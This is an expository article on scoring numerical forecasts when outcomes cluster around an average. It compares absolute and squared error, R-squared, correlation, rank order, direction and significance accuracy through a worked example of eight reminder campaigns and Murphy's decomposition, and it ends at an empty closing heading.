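# Measuring the skill of numerical forecasts when outcomes cluster around an average: absolute error, correlation, rank order and direction

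## The measures and a worked example

A numerical forecast is a number that someone states in advance for a quantity that becomes known later, such as the flow of a river or the result of an experiment. A single forecast can be judged only by its distance from the outcome. Forecasts for many cases can be at the right general level but put the cases in the wrong order, or get the order right and the level badly wrong. Statisticians have measures for each of these qualities but have not agreed on a single measure to represent them all. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, found no consensus on a standard measure in machine learning, where many studies report squared or absolute errors, and argued for R-squared instead.

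The choice of measure matters most when the targets are clustered. A target is the true or measured number used to check a forecast, and targets are clustered when their spread is small compared with their average size or with the noise in measuring them. A forecaster can then achieve small errors by predicting the average every time, without knowing which cases are higher than others.

Experiments on human behaviour often produce targets that cluster around an average. The target is usually a treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with a control group, and similar interventions tend to have similar effects. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a trial in which nearly 700,000 pharmacy patients received either one of 22 text-message reminders to get a flu shot or no message. All 22 reminders did significantly better than no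 message. *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a later trial on COVID-19 boosters, in which an ordinary well-designed reminder achieved about 80% of the benefit of the best intervention.

Researchers now ask language models to forecast such effects before a trial starts. Suppose a model forecasts the effects of eight reminder campaigns. Most of the effects are near 3 percentage points, and the forecasts miss by a little under 1 point on average. That average alone is not enough to tell whether the model forecasts well.

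### Error and the constant baseline

Write fᵢ for the forecast in case i, tᵢ for the target, n for the number of cases, and f̄ and t̄ for the averages of the forecasts and the targets. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between forecast and target, ignoring sign:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |fᵢ − tᵢ|

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared distances:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − tᵢ)²

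MAE is in the units of the target, here percentage points, and is easy to explain. MSE is in squared units, and one miss of 4 points adds as much to it as sixteen misses of 1 point. Its square root, the root-mean-square error, is in the original units but still gives extra weight to large misses.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had language models forecast the results of economics studies from the plans that researchers had registered in advance. Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, which puts different outcomes on one scale. On 862 questions from 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onward, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a mean absolute error of 0.098 SD. The median was 0.053 SD, so a minority of large errors accounts for much of the mean.

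Whether 0.098 SD is a small error depends on what a forecaster with no knowledge of the individual studies would have scored. A constant baseline provides this comparison by giving the same number for every case, usually the mean or median of past targets. Vivalt used two baselines of this type. One always predicts zero, and the other predicts, for all the questions in a paper, the mean effect found in the other papers. Astra's MSE was 0.0213, against 0.0400 for the zero forecast and 0.0348 for the other papers' mean. The size of the improvement depends on the error measure. Compared with the second baseline, Astra's MSE was 39% lower, but its mean absolute error was only 20% lower (0.098 against 0.122). Most of the gap between the two percentages comes from the squaring, since the root-mean-square error was about 22% lower.

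A language model can end up making the same forecast as a constant baseline. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) had language models simulate the participants of two COVID-19 vaccination trials. In the part of the Swedish trial's sample held back for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points, while the four other treatments changed it by between −2.1 and 0.8 points. Among the openly available models without extra training, only OLMo 2 7B came close to these effects, because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every group and therefore no treatment effect. Forecasting no effect for every treatment gave a root-mean-square error of 2.3 points in that trial, while models trained on a pilot sample from the same trial had errors between 2.3 and 3.0 points.

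*Time to Revist Exact Match* (2025) tested language models on questions whose answers are dates. In one group of questions, the dates hardly varied, and no model had a lower mean absolute scaled error (MAE divided by the error of a simple reference forecast) than a baseline that always gave the median date. On a percentage-based error measure, every model beat the same baseline on those questions.

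### R-squared, and the other R-squared

R-squared puts the comparison with a constant baseline inside the measure:

R-squared = 1 − (MSE of the forecaster) / (MSE of always forecasting t̄) = 1 − Σ (fᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and a forecaster who does exactly as well as the targets' mean scores 0. The score has no lower limit for predictions of new cases (*The out-of-sample R^2*, 2023). In simulations by Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, models with nearly as many predictors as observations scored as low as −29. Hydrologists use the same formula, called Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, to score models of river flow. The baseline is slightly unfair to forecasters, because they don't know the targets' mean in advance and can only estimate it from past targets.

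The denominator of R-squared is n times the variance of the targets, so it is small when the targets cluster. An MSE of 1.3 squared points gives an R-squared of about 0.99 if the targets have a standard deviation of 10 points, but zero if their standard deviation is 1.14 points.

For forecasts of new cases, R-squared is not the square of the correlation coefficient, though many readers know it as that. Tipton explains that fitting a line by least squares leaves the errors uncorrelated with the fitted values, which makes the two quantities equal on the data used for fitting. They differ for new cases because nothing forces the predictions to have the right scale. The confusion is an old one, and *Pitfalls of R2*, the guide to the statistical software kvr2, reports that Tarald Kvålseth counted eight existing formulas for R-squared in 1985. The formulas agree for ordinary linear regression with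 an intercept but can differ widely in other settings.

Squaring a correlation also removes its sign. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for predicting how accurate a machine-learning model will be on unfamiliar data, includes a case where a method's scores ran opposite to the true accuracies but "R-squared" was very high. This is possible only if R-squared was calculated from a line fitted to the points afterwards, which can slope downward. Under the definition above, R-squared cannot exceed zero when the scores run opposite to the targets.

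### Correlation and rank order

The Pearson correlation, r, expresses how closely forecasts and targets follow a straight line:

r = Σ (fᵢ − f̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

It runs from −1 to 1. The formula subtracts each average and divides by each spread, so adding 10 to every forecast, or tripling every forecast, leaves r where it was. For a constant baseline every fᵢ − f̄ is zero, the fraction becomes zero over zero, and r has no value. (Some analysts enter a zero in that place. This is a convention, and the formula does not supply it.)

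The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. One replaces each forecast with its rank, starting from 1 for the smallest, does the same for the targets, and applies the formula above. Because only order counts, it equals 1 whenever a higher forecast always goes with a higher target, even if the relation between them is curved. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExAtlas*, used it to check a system that predicts the effect of one social-science experiment from a weighted average of earlier ones. They obtained 0.830 for studies in management and psychology and 0.709 for education, on the minority of cases where the system had enough related studies to make a prediction.

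Forecasts can correlate strongly with outcomes and still have large errors. Ashokkumar and three co-authors had GPT-4 simulate the respondents of 70 survey experiments with 469 effects. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* reports that the predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too big. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) covers forecasts of how language models will score on tests of their abilities. GPT-5 had the lowest MAE, at almost 15 points, and the paper notes that forecasts with errors of this size may still put the scores in the right relative order.

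### Direction and statistical significance

Two further measures reduce each forecast to a yes or a no. Directional accuracy is the share of cases in which forecast and target have the same sign, or lie on the same side of some reference value c:

directional accuracy = share of cases with sign(fᵢ − c) = sign(tᵢ − c)

For treatment effects, c is normally zero, and the measure shows how often the forecast correctly predicted whether the intervention would raise or lower the outcome. Bao and colleagues report a match in 568 of 590 cases, or 96%. An economist who forecasts inflation would more likely set c to the current rate, so that the measure shows how often the forecast correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall.

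Significance accuracy is the share of effects for which the forecast correctly predicts whether the study finds a statistically significant result. A result is usually called significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error is the typical amount the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study. If sᵢ is the standard error in case i, the forecast is right when |fᵢ|/sᵢ and |tᵢ|/sᵢ are both above 1.96 or both below it.

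Some researchers combine direction with statistical significance. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts each effect into one of three classes (positive, negative, or no signal at the 95% level) and counts a success only when the human and simulated experiments fall into the same class. They did so in all three experiments on individual decisions. For group decisions, the human and simulated effects had the same sign in five of six comparisons. A simulation has its own confidence interval, but when a forecaster gives only a single number, the evaluator has to use the study's standard error instead.

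### Eight effects and four forecasters

Suppose the true effects of the eight campaigns are 1.0, 2.0, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 4.0 and 5.0 percentage points. Their mean and median are both 3. Their variance, dividing by n, is 1.2925, so the standard deviation is about 1.14 points. Four forecasters try to predict these effects.

- A is the constant baseline and always gives 3.
- B gives twice the true effect.
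- C gives 3 minus a tenth of the true effect's deviation from 3. C's forecasts barely move, and they move the wrong way.
- D gives 3 plus half of the deviation. D moves the right way and not far enough.

| True effect | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 4.0 | 3.10 | 2.50 |
| 2.6 | 3 | 5.2 | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| 2.9 | 3 | 5.8 | 3.01 | 2.95 |
| 3.1 | 3 | 6.2 | 2.99 | 3.05 |
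| 3.4 | 3 | 6.8 | 2.96 | 3.20 |
| 4.0 | 3 | 8.0 | 2.90 | 3.50 |
| 5.0 | 3 | 10.0 | 2.80 | 4.00 |

For the significance row in the next table, we assume that each study's estimate equals the true effect and has a standard error of 1 point. An effect then counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 points, and seven of the eight do.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (points) | 0.875 | 3.0 | 0.9625 | 0.4375 |
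| MSE (squared points) | 1.29 | 10.29 | 1.56 | 0.32 |
| R-squared | 0 | −6.96 | −0.21 | 0.75 |
| Pearson correlation | undefined | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation | undefined | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Directional accuracy (from zero) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Significance accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

C ranks the campaigns in exactly the reverse order, so a health department that trusted it would pick the worst of the eight messages. Yet C's MAE is only 10% above the baseline's, a difference of less than a tenth of a point (1.0 against 0.9 when rounded to one decimal place). The difference is small because C's forecasts all lie between 2.8 and 3.2, so close to the average that departing from it in the wrong direction adds little error. C's R-squared is negative, but −0.21 looks like the score of a mildly poor forecaster, and many quite different sets of forecasts would give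 the same value.

B, the reverse case, puts the campaigns in perfect order but has the largest error of the four, more than three times that of a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual campaigns. If the department followed B's advice, it would pick the best message but expect twice the benefit it gets. Halving B's forecasts would make them perfect, but only someone who had noticed B's habit on earlier campaigns would know to do that. B and D score the same on both correlations, although D's MAE is about a seventh of B's. Error and correlation rank B and C in opposite orders, even though an exact formula connects the two measures if the level and spread of the forecasts are also known.

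Squared correlation would be worse than either because it is 1 for B, C and D. C would therefore get a perfect score in a paper that reported squared correlation as R-squared.

The Pearson and Spearman correlations agree throughout the table because each forecaster's numbers, apart from A's, lie on a straight line when plotted against the truth. If D misplaced a decimal point and wrote 40 instead of 4.0 for the largest effect, the Spearman correlation would stay at 1 because the order would still be right. The Pearson correlation would drop to 0.69, and D's MAE would rise from 0.4375 to about 4.7, the worst in the table.

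All four forecasters score the same on the last two rows, direction and significance. They score 100% on direction because all eight effects and all the forecasts are positive. On significance, all four are wrong about the smallest campaign, where the true effect of 1.0 is not significant but every forecast is 2.0 or more, which is above the cut-off. Both measures depend heavily on how common each answer is. In the flu-shot trial that Duckworth and Milkman describe, all 22 messages beat the control significantly, so forecasting the same positive number for every message would have scored 100% on both measures, provided the number was large enough to clear the cut-off.

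These ties depend on the standard error and the reference value. B and D clear the significance cut-off for the smallest campaign by only 0.04 points. If the standard error were 1.05 instead of 1, the cut-off would rise to about 2.06, and A and C would drop to 75% while B and D stayed at 87.5%. Direction is even more sensitive to the reference value. When it is measured from 3 instead of zero, D is right in all eight cases, B in five and C in none. A always forecasts 3, so there is no direction to score.

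## How error, correlation and spread are linked by algebra

Error and correlation ranked forecasters B and C in opposite orders. The formula that connects the two measures, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1988, explains why. It appears in the World Meteorological Organization's rules for scoring forecasts one month to two years ahead, *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*. Under those rules, forecasting centres report the formula's separate terms as well as the total.

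### Murphy's decomposition

The forecasts and the targets have standard deviations s_f and s_t, both calculated by dividing by n. The level bias, b = f̄ − t̄, is the average forecast minus the average target. The spread ratio, k = s_f / s_t, is below 1 when the forecasts vary less than the targets.

Each error has a part that is the same in every case and a part that varies:

fᵢ − tᵢ = b + [(fᵢ − f̄) − (tᵢ − t̄)]

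Now square both sides and average over the cases. The bracket averages to zero, so the cross term disappears:

MSE = b² + (1/n) Σ [(fᵢ − f̄) − (tᵢ − t̄)]²

Expanding the square gives the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the targets, minus twice their covariance. By the definition of the Pearson correlation, the covariance is r × s_f × s_t. Therefore

MSE = b² + s_f² + s_t² − 2 r s_f s_t

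Always forecasting the targets' mean gives an MSE of s_t². Dividing by that and subtracting the result from 1 turns the left side into R-squared:

R-squared = 2rk − k² − (b/s_t)²

Because 2rk − k² equals r² − (r − k)², this becomes

R-squared = r² − (r − k)² − (b/s_t)²

The first term rewards forecasts for a linear relationship with the targets, whether positive or negative. The second penalizes forecasts whose spread is wrong for their correlation, as well as those negatively correlated with the targets. The third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average.

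| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation r | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Spread ratio k | 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Level bias b (points) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| r² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread penalty (r − k)² | 1 | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| Level penalty (b/s_t)² | 6.96 | 0 | 0 |
| R-squared | −6.96 | −0.21 | 0.75 |

The last row matches the values calculated directly from the errors. (The constant baseline A has no correlation, but its covariance with the targets is zero, so the formula before the last step gives it an R-squared of 0.)

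B scores badly mainly because doubling every effect raised its average forecast from 3 to 6. Subtracting 3 from every forecast would raise R-squared only to 0, the baseline's score, because the forecasts would still be spread twice as widely as they should be. C's spread penalty is larger than the credit of 1. This is true for any negative correlation, because a spread ratio cannot be negative. The penalty is only 0.21 larger than the credit because C's forecasts hardly vary.

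These three correlations are all perfect, unlike those of real forecasts. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, an online guide by a working group of weather researchers, gives a more ordinary example with ten temperature forecasts. They correlate at 0.914 with the observed temperatures, are 0.8 degrees too warm on average and have a spread ratio of 0.77. The formula gives 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.803. Dividing the MSE of 10 by the variance of 50.76 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the same number.

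The WMO version has a small extra term, because its baseline for each year is the average of the other years. That baseline's MSE is s_t² multiplied by n²/(n − 1)², which adds 7% with 30 years of data and 31% with eight campaigns. Leaving out each year's own target makes the baseline fairer, but in small samples it noticeably lowers the baseline when the target is high and raises it when the target is low. With eight campaigns, the baseline has a correlation of −1 with the targets and a spread ratio of 1/7, which makes it a slightly worse version of C. Scored against it, C would have an R-squared of +0.07.

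### The best spread for a given correlation

Suppose a forecaster cannot improve a positive correlation with the targets but can choose the level and spread of the forecasts. R-squared is then highest, at r², when b = 0 and k = r, because both penalties are zero. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the forecasts should be 30% of that of the targets.

Giving forecasts the same spread as the targets increases their error, though it seems more natural. With k = 1 and no level bias, R-squared is 2r − 1, so the forecaster loses to the constant baseline unless r is above 0.5. WMO gives this threshold as approximate because its formula has an extra term. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2015) likewise equates an anomaly correlation of 50% with the error of forecasting the climate average, where an anomaly is a departure from that average. More generally,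 an unbiased forecaster beats the baseline only if k is below 2r.

To move a set of forecasts to the best level and spread, replace each f with

t̄ + (r/k)(f − f̄)

Suppose a forecaster predicts the effects of text-message campaigns, and the forecasts have the same mean (3 points) and spread as the true effects. If the correlation r is 0.3, multiplying each forecast's distance from the mean by 0.3 changes a forecast of 5 to 3.6. This raises R-squared from −0.40 to 0.09 without changing the correlation or the order of the campaigns. In practice the forecaster has to estimate r and the targets' mean from earlier cases, but a moderate error in r does little harm. A spread ratio of 0.2 or 0.4 instead of 0.3 would still give an R-squared of 0.08.

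Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) state the rule as a proposition in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*. After the best possible rescaling, the spread ratio equals the absolute value of the correlation. If the correlation is negative, the rescaling also reverses the direction of the forecasts. In their explanation, a target consists of a part that is predictable from the available information and a remainder that is not. The best forecast under squared error is the predictable part, which varies less than the target because it leaves out the remainder. Its spread ratio equals its correlation with the target, so someone who used all the information and made no mistakes would arrive at k = r without aiming for it.

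So pulling forecasts toward the mean can be correct rather than overly cautious, although the JWGFVR guide warns that root-mean-square error may encourage conservative forecasting. For example, GPT-4 predicted oversized effects for survey experiments, and more shrinkage would have helped.

Switching to absolute error does not always remove the incentive to shrink forecasts. MAE is lowest when each forecast is the median of the possible outcomes, and MSE is lowest when it is the mean. Wan and colleagues point out that if the unpredictable remainder is symmetric around zero, the median and mean are equal and the shrinkage is the same. The two differ when outcomes are skewed, as in solar power. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, report that forecasts with the lowest MSE always vary less than the observations, while forecasts with the lowest MAE come closer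 to the observed spread.

A forecaster can in principle remove both penalties afterwards, so r² is the R-squared that the forecasts could reach. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, called this potential skill to distinguish it from actual skill. Mayer and Yang illustrate the gap between the two in a comparison of 32,400 ways of turning weather forecasts into solar power forecasts. The forecasts with the lowest MSE cut root-mean-square error by 36.1% relative to a simple reference, and those with the lowest MAE cut it by 33.7%. After the best linear rescaling, the cuts would be 36.4% and 36.1%. Nearly all of the difference between the two sets of forecasts therefore came from level and spread. Mayer and Yang add that badly biased forecasts can also have high potential skill. B is an extreme example, with a potential R-squared of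 1.

### Shrunk forecasts and uninformed forecasts

After proper shrinkage, forecasts based on a weak but real signal look much like forecasts based on no signal. In the campaign example, a forecaster with r = 0.1 should give forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, which is also the standard deviation of C's forecasts. Rounding to the nearest half point would make either forecaster's forecasts identical to the constant baseline.

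The two differ in how the targets move when the forecasts move. A line fitted to predict the targets from the forecasts has a slope of r/k. The slope is 1 when the shrinkage is right. It is 2 for D, who has shrunk too far, 0.5 for B and −10 for C. When forecasts vary at random, the slope is close to zero, and stretching them only adds error. When the forecasts are all the same, the slope cannot be estimated.

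Economists have used this regression since Mincer and Zarnowitz introduced it in 1969. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, build on it to split the average error into three parts:

error = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the error that the fitted line would remove. Uncertainty is the error of a constant forecast, and discrimination is how much the corrected forecasts reduce that error. For squared error, this is Murphy's formula again, in squared units. Uncertainty equals s_t², discrimination equals r² s_t², and miscalibration contains both of the formula's penalties. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) sets out a similar split for AI weather forecasts.

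A constant forecast at the right level has neither miscalibration nor discrimination. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) compares it with better-informed forecasters. The target is a predictable number plus noise, each with a variance of 1, so always forecasting the mean gives an MSE of 2. A forecaster who reports the predictable number has an MSE of 1. One who reports it with the wrong sign has an MSE of 5, worse than the constant, but has the same discrimination as the informed forecaster, because a user who knew the sign was reversed could correct it. C is in the same position as this last forecaster.

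Splitting the error into components can reveal differences that are not visible in the total. Dimitriadis and Puke compared a survey of professional forecasters with a survey of consumers, both on expected US inflation. The professionals had smaller errors, but the difference was usually not statistically significant. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the professionals were significantly better at telling high inflation from low.

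Forecasts can also be flat for both reasons at once. Wan and colleagues trained a model to forecast the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks. After training on squared error, the model produced forecasts with 0.027 times the spread of the actual returns and a correlation of 0.046 with them across stocks. Some flatness was right, since so little was predictable. But the same model reached a correlation of 0.124 when trained on correlation instead, so the first version had also missed information about which stocks would do better. Training on correlation didn't fix the scale of the forecasts, which varied 25 times as much as the returns, with an MSE almost a thousand times higher. Training on a mixture of the two goals kept the correlation (0.126) and reduced the spread to 1.8 times that of the returns.

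For changes in trading volume, which are easier to predict, training on squared error alone gave a correlation of 0.53 and a spread ratio of 0.39. The collapse in the forecasts of returns was therefore not a general defect of the model.

### How little error falls when the ordering is real

When the forecasts' level and spread are set to minimize MSE, the MSE is (1 − r²) s_t², so the root-mean-square error is √(1 − r²) times the baseline's. If forecasts and targets are normally distributed, the same factor applies to MAE. The next table compares the fall in error with the chance of ranking two randomly chosen cases correctly, which is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π for normal variables.

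| Correlation r | Fall in error relative to the baseline | Chance of ordering a random pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 86% |

If forecasts correlate with outcomes at r = 0.5, a health department using them to choose between two random campaigns would pick the better one two times in three. The forecasts' root-mean-square error would be 0.98 points, compared with 1.14 for predicting the average every time. Halving that baseline error would require a correlation of 0.87.

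The two columns grow at different rates because, for small r, the fall in error is about r²/2 and the gain in ordering is about r/π. Reducing a weak correlation to a third of its size therefore reduces the gain in ordering to about a third and the fall in error to about a ninth.

The ordering formula comes from a geometric argument, which Wan and colleagues set out and trace to Sheppard in 1899. Subtracting one independent case from another, for both the forecasts and the targets, gives two differences that are normal with mean zero and still have correlation r. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives u for the forecasts and v for the targets, with v = ru + √(1 − r²) w, where w is a normal variable independent of u. In a plot of u against w, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The points with u above zero fill half the plane, as do the points with v above zero,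 and the two halves overlap in a wedge of angle π − arccos(r). An equal wedge on the opposite side contains the points where both differences are negative. Together the wedges take up 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of the circle. Psychologists use this conversion to explain correlations to lay readers, and Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) credit Dunlap with extending this kind of plain-language measure to correlations in 1994.

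The assumption of independent cases matters. Wan and colleagues constructed forecasts for two quantities, with each forecast correlating at 0.3 with its own target over time. The squared error stayed at 1.40, but the chance of correctly saying which quantity would be higher ranged from 69% down to 52%, depending on how closely the forecast for one quantity also followed the other's target. Averaging errors one case at a time cannot reveal this difference.

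### What clustering does to the same error

The same error gives a lower R-squared when the targets cluster. In Murphy's formula, R-squared equals the squared correlation, r², minus two penalties that are never negative, so r² is at least as large as R-squared. The next table assumes a root-mean-square error of 1 point, for which R-squared is 1 − 1/s_t².

| SD of targets (points) | R-squared | Lowest possible correlation |
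|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | −0.23 | −1 |

(The third column assumes that the correlation is not negative when R-squared is positive, which the formula guarantees: with a negative r, 2rk − k² is below zero.)

If the targets have a standard deviation of 3 points, an error of 1 point guarantees that the forecasts are ordered well, because forecasts that confused high targets with low ones would have a larger error. This guarantee weakens as the standard deviation shrinks, and it disappears once the standard deviation falls to 1 point. Below that, the same error is possible whether the forecasts are in nearly perfect order or completely reversed.

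The same correlation can also produce different errors, depending on the spread of the targets. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.5 and the best spread has an error of 2.6 points when the targets' standard deviation is 3, and 0.95 points when it is 1.1. The second error is much smaller, although the forecaster is equally good at ordering in both cases. Errors in points from two sets of experiments are therefore hard to compare without knowing the spread of the targets in each.

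### Changes that leave a score untouched

Another way to see what a measure rewards is to alter all the forecasts in some regular way and check whether the score moves.

| Change to every forecast | MAE, MSE and R-squared | Pearson | Spearman | Direction from zero | Significance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same number | Can change | Same | Same | Can change | Can change |
| Multiply by the same positive number | Can change | Same | Same | Same | Can change |
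| Cube it | Can change | Can change | Same | Same | Can change |
| Reverse its sign | Can change | Sign flips | Sign flips | Right and wrong swap | Same |

If a forecaster gave the cube of each true campaign effect, the Spearman correlation would be 1 and the Pearson correlation 0.92, but the forecast for the best campaign would be 125 points instead of 5. Any other change that preserves the order of the forecasts would also leave the Spearman correlation at 1, but directional accuracy is sure to stay the same only if positive forecasts stay positive and negative ones stay negative.

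Significance accuracy ignores signs, so a forecaster who expected every helpful message to do equally large harm would lose nothing on it.

MAE and MSE stay the same if a forecast moves to the other side of its target at the same distance, but the order of the forecasts can change. Suppose two campaigns have true effects of 2.9 and 3.1 points. Forecasts of 2.6 and 3.4 put them in the right order and forecasts of 3.2 and 2.8 put them in the wrong one, although all four forecasts are off by 0.3. If the true effects were further apart, at 1 and 5 points, errors of 0.3 could not change the order.

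## The case for error scored against a baseline

People will use the forecast as a number, so its score should depend on how far it is from the truth. When targets cluster, putting them in the wrong order often does little harm, but misjudging their general level can do a lot. For example, a health department that picks a campaign worth 2.9 points over one worth 3.1 loses only 0.2 points. Clustering also makes small errors easy to achieve, but dividing the forecast's error by the error of a constant baseline corrects for that.

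### A user who compares an effect with a cost

Suppose each of the eight campaigns costs the equivalent of a 3.8-point effect, and the department runs every campaign whose forecast is higher than that. Only the campaigns with effects of 4.0 and 5.0 are worth running, and together they bring in 1.4 points more than they cost. If the department relied on B, who orders the campaigns perfectly but doubles every effect, it would run seven of them and lose 3.6 points overall. It would do better with the constant baseline, which would lead it to run none and lose nothing.

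The next table gives the department's total loss over the eight campaigns, in points, compared with having perfect forecasts.

| Break-even value | A (constant) | B (doubled) | C (reversed) | D (halfway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 points | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.9 points | 3.1 | 1.2 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Average over all values from 1 to 5 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

At a break-even value of 2.9, B is more useful than A, and C is the worst of the four because it leads the department to run the six weakest campaigns. MAE doesn't show this, since B has by far the worst MAE. But averaged over the whole range of costs, forecasts with larger errors lead to larger losses, and C's reversed order causes smaller losses than B's inflated level.

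A forecast f leads to a wrong decision only if the break-even value c lies between f and the true effect t. The loss is then |t − c|, which cannot exceed the absolute error |f − t|. Adding up |t − c| over every c between f and t gives (f − t)²/2, so if c is equally likely to fall anywhere, the average loss is proportional to the squared error. This assumes that the department takes the forecasts at face value and has not learned to halve B's.

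### Which number gives the smallest expected error

The true effect is unknown when the forecaster writes down a number, so that number has to summarize a range of possibilities. The best summary depends on the error measure. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, set out the theory. He starts from a scoring function S(x, y), which is the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. The function is consistent for a summary T of the forecaster's probability distribution, such as its mean, if reporting T gives the lowest expected penalty:

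E[S(T, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every alternative forecast x

Here Y is the uncertain outcome, and the inequality has to hold for every distribution that the forecaster might have in mind.

Absolute error is consistent for the median, meaning that forecasting the median minimizes the expected error. Raising a forecast by a small step adds that step to the error if the outcome is lower and subtracts it if the outcome is higher. Once half the probability lies on each side, no further step lowers the expected error. Squared error is consistent for the mean, because the expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome y plus (x − mean)². Other functions are also consistent for the mean, and all have the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where φ is convex. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error.

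When outcomes are skewed, the best forecast can differ greatly from one error measure to another. Kolassa (2020) discussed this problem in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) repeats an example of Kolassa's in which the outcome follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a long right tail. The best forecast is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under absolute error, and 0.693 under absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome.

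Means are more practical than medians for adding forecasts together, because the means of separate outcomes sum exactly to the mean of their total. Two independent outcomes of this kind have medians that sum to 3.356, but the median of their total is about 3.672. A department that wants the total benefit of several campaigns therefore needs forecasts of the mean, which squared error rewards. So does a department that weighs a campaign's average benefit against its cost.

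### A constant that beats the expert

Gneiting's simulation shows what can go wrong when the forecaster and the evaluator have different summaries in mind. The target is a volatile asset value, Y = Z², where Z is normal with mean zero and a variance σ² that changes daily. Each day's variance is 0.20 times the previous day's Z², plus 0.75 times the previous day's variance, plus 0.05.

Three forecasters predict the value one day ahead. The statistician knows the process and today's variance, so she predicts σ², the true mean. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist 0.05. The table gives their average errors over 100,000 days. Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast.

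| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist (always 5) | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist (always 0.05) | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, despite knowing nothing about which days will be high. The statistician clearly wins on squared error. The bottom row shows a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows and also knows in advance which error measure will be used. For absolute error, this forecaster reports the median, 0.455σ², and scores 0.86 against the pessimist's 0.96. For percentage error, the best strategy is to forecast a value close to zero (Gneiting used 10⁻¹⁰).

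The simulation is strong evidence against asking for "a forecast" and choosing the measure afterwards. It is weaker evidence against MAE itself, because the informed forecaster has the lowest MAE once she reports the median. The result also depends on skew, since with symmetric outcomes the statistician's mean would equal the median, however tightly the targets clustered.

But treatment effects can be skewed if most interventions do nothing and a few work very well. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, describes the same problem for products that sell only occasionally. Median daily sales are zero, so a flat forecast of zero has the lowest MAE but is no use for deciding how much to stock. He advises forecasters to start from the decision, work out which summary statistic it requires, and then choose an error measure.

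Dividing by a baseline's error does not solve this problem. The pessimist in Gneiting's simulation always forecasts the same value and has an MAE of 0.96, so the best constant forecast must have an MAE of 0.96 or less, and the statistician would still lose to it. Squared error gives the desired result, with the statistician beating the baseline and the pessimist losing to it. Gneiting's averages imply that the outcomes had a mean of about 1.0 and that always forecasting this mean would have given an MSE of about 6.7. R-squared is then about 0.24 for the statistician and −0.13 for the pessimist.

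Some researchers doubt that the mismatch matters much in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical comparison of forecasting methods that found only small discrepancies between error measures. *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that matching the measure to the use is impractical, because a single forecast has many uses, and that there is little evidence that doing so would change which method does best. The mismatch may well matter little when all the methods try to track the same series. These arguments are less reassuring when one competitor is a constant, because the constant can be set at the median while an informed forecaster reports means.

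### Dividing by the baseline's error

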